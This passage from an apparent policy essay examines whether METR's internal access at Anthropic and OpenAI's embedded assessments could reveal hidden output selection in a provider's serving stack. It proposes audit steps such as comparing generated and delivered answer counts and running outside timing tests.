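Someone with access to the serving system could settle much of this by reading its code and logs. Two leading companies have recently given outside evaluators internal access, though not for this purpose. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require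 them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope.

It is unclear whether either arrangement covers the serving stack, the software between the model and the customer. Anthropic describes the aim as independent assessment of its "models and safety practices", which is broad enough to include hidden output selection but doesn't require anyone to look for it. OpenAI's agreements could also cover the serving stack, depending on each one's scope.

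The first major publication from METR's access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This evidence would not show how many drafts the service generates for each customer request.

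The publication also shows how redaction could limit a finding about selection. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. A provider might well redact details of its serving system for the same reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers would at least know some was missing.

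To rule out hidden selection, evaluators would have to compare the number of answers the production servers generate with the number customers receive, and get an explanation for any difference. They would also need to draw the sample of requests themselves and confirm that the logs cover every server. Their result would hold only for the period they examined, because the provider can change its serving software afterward. They could then check for such a change by regularly running timing and length-limit tests from outside.
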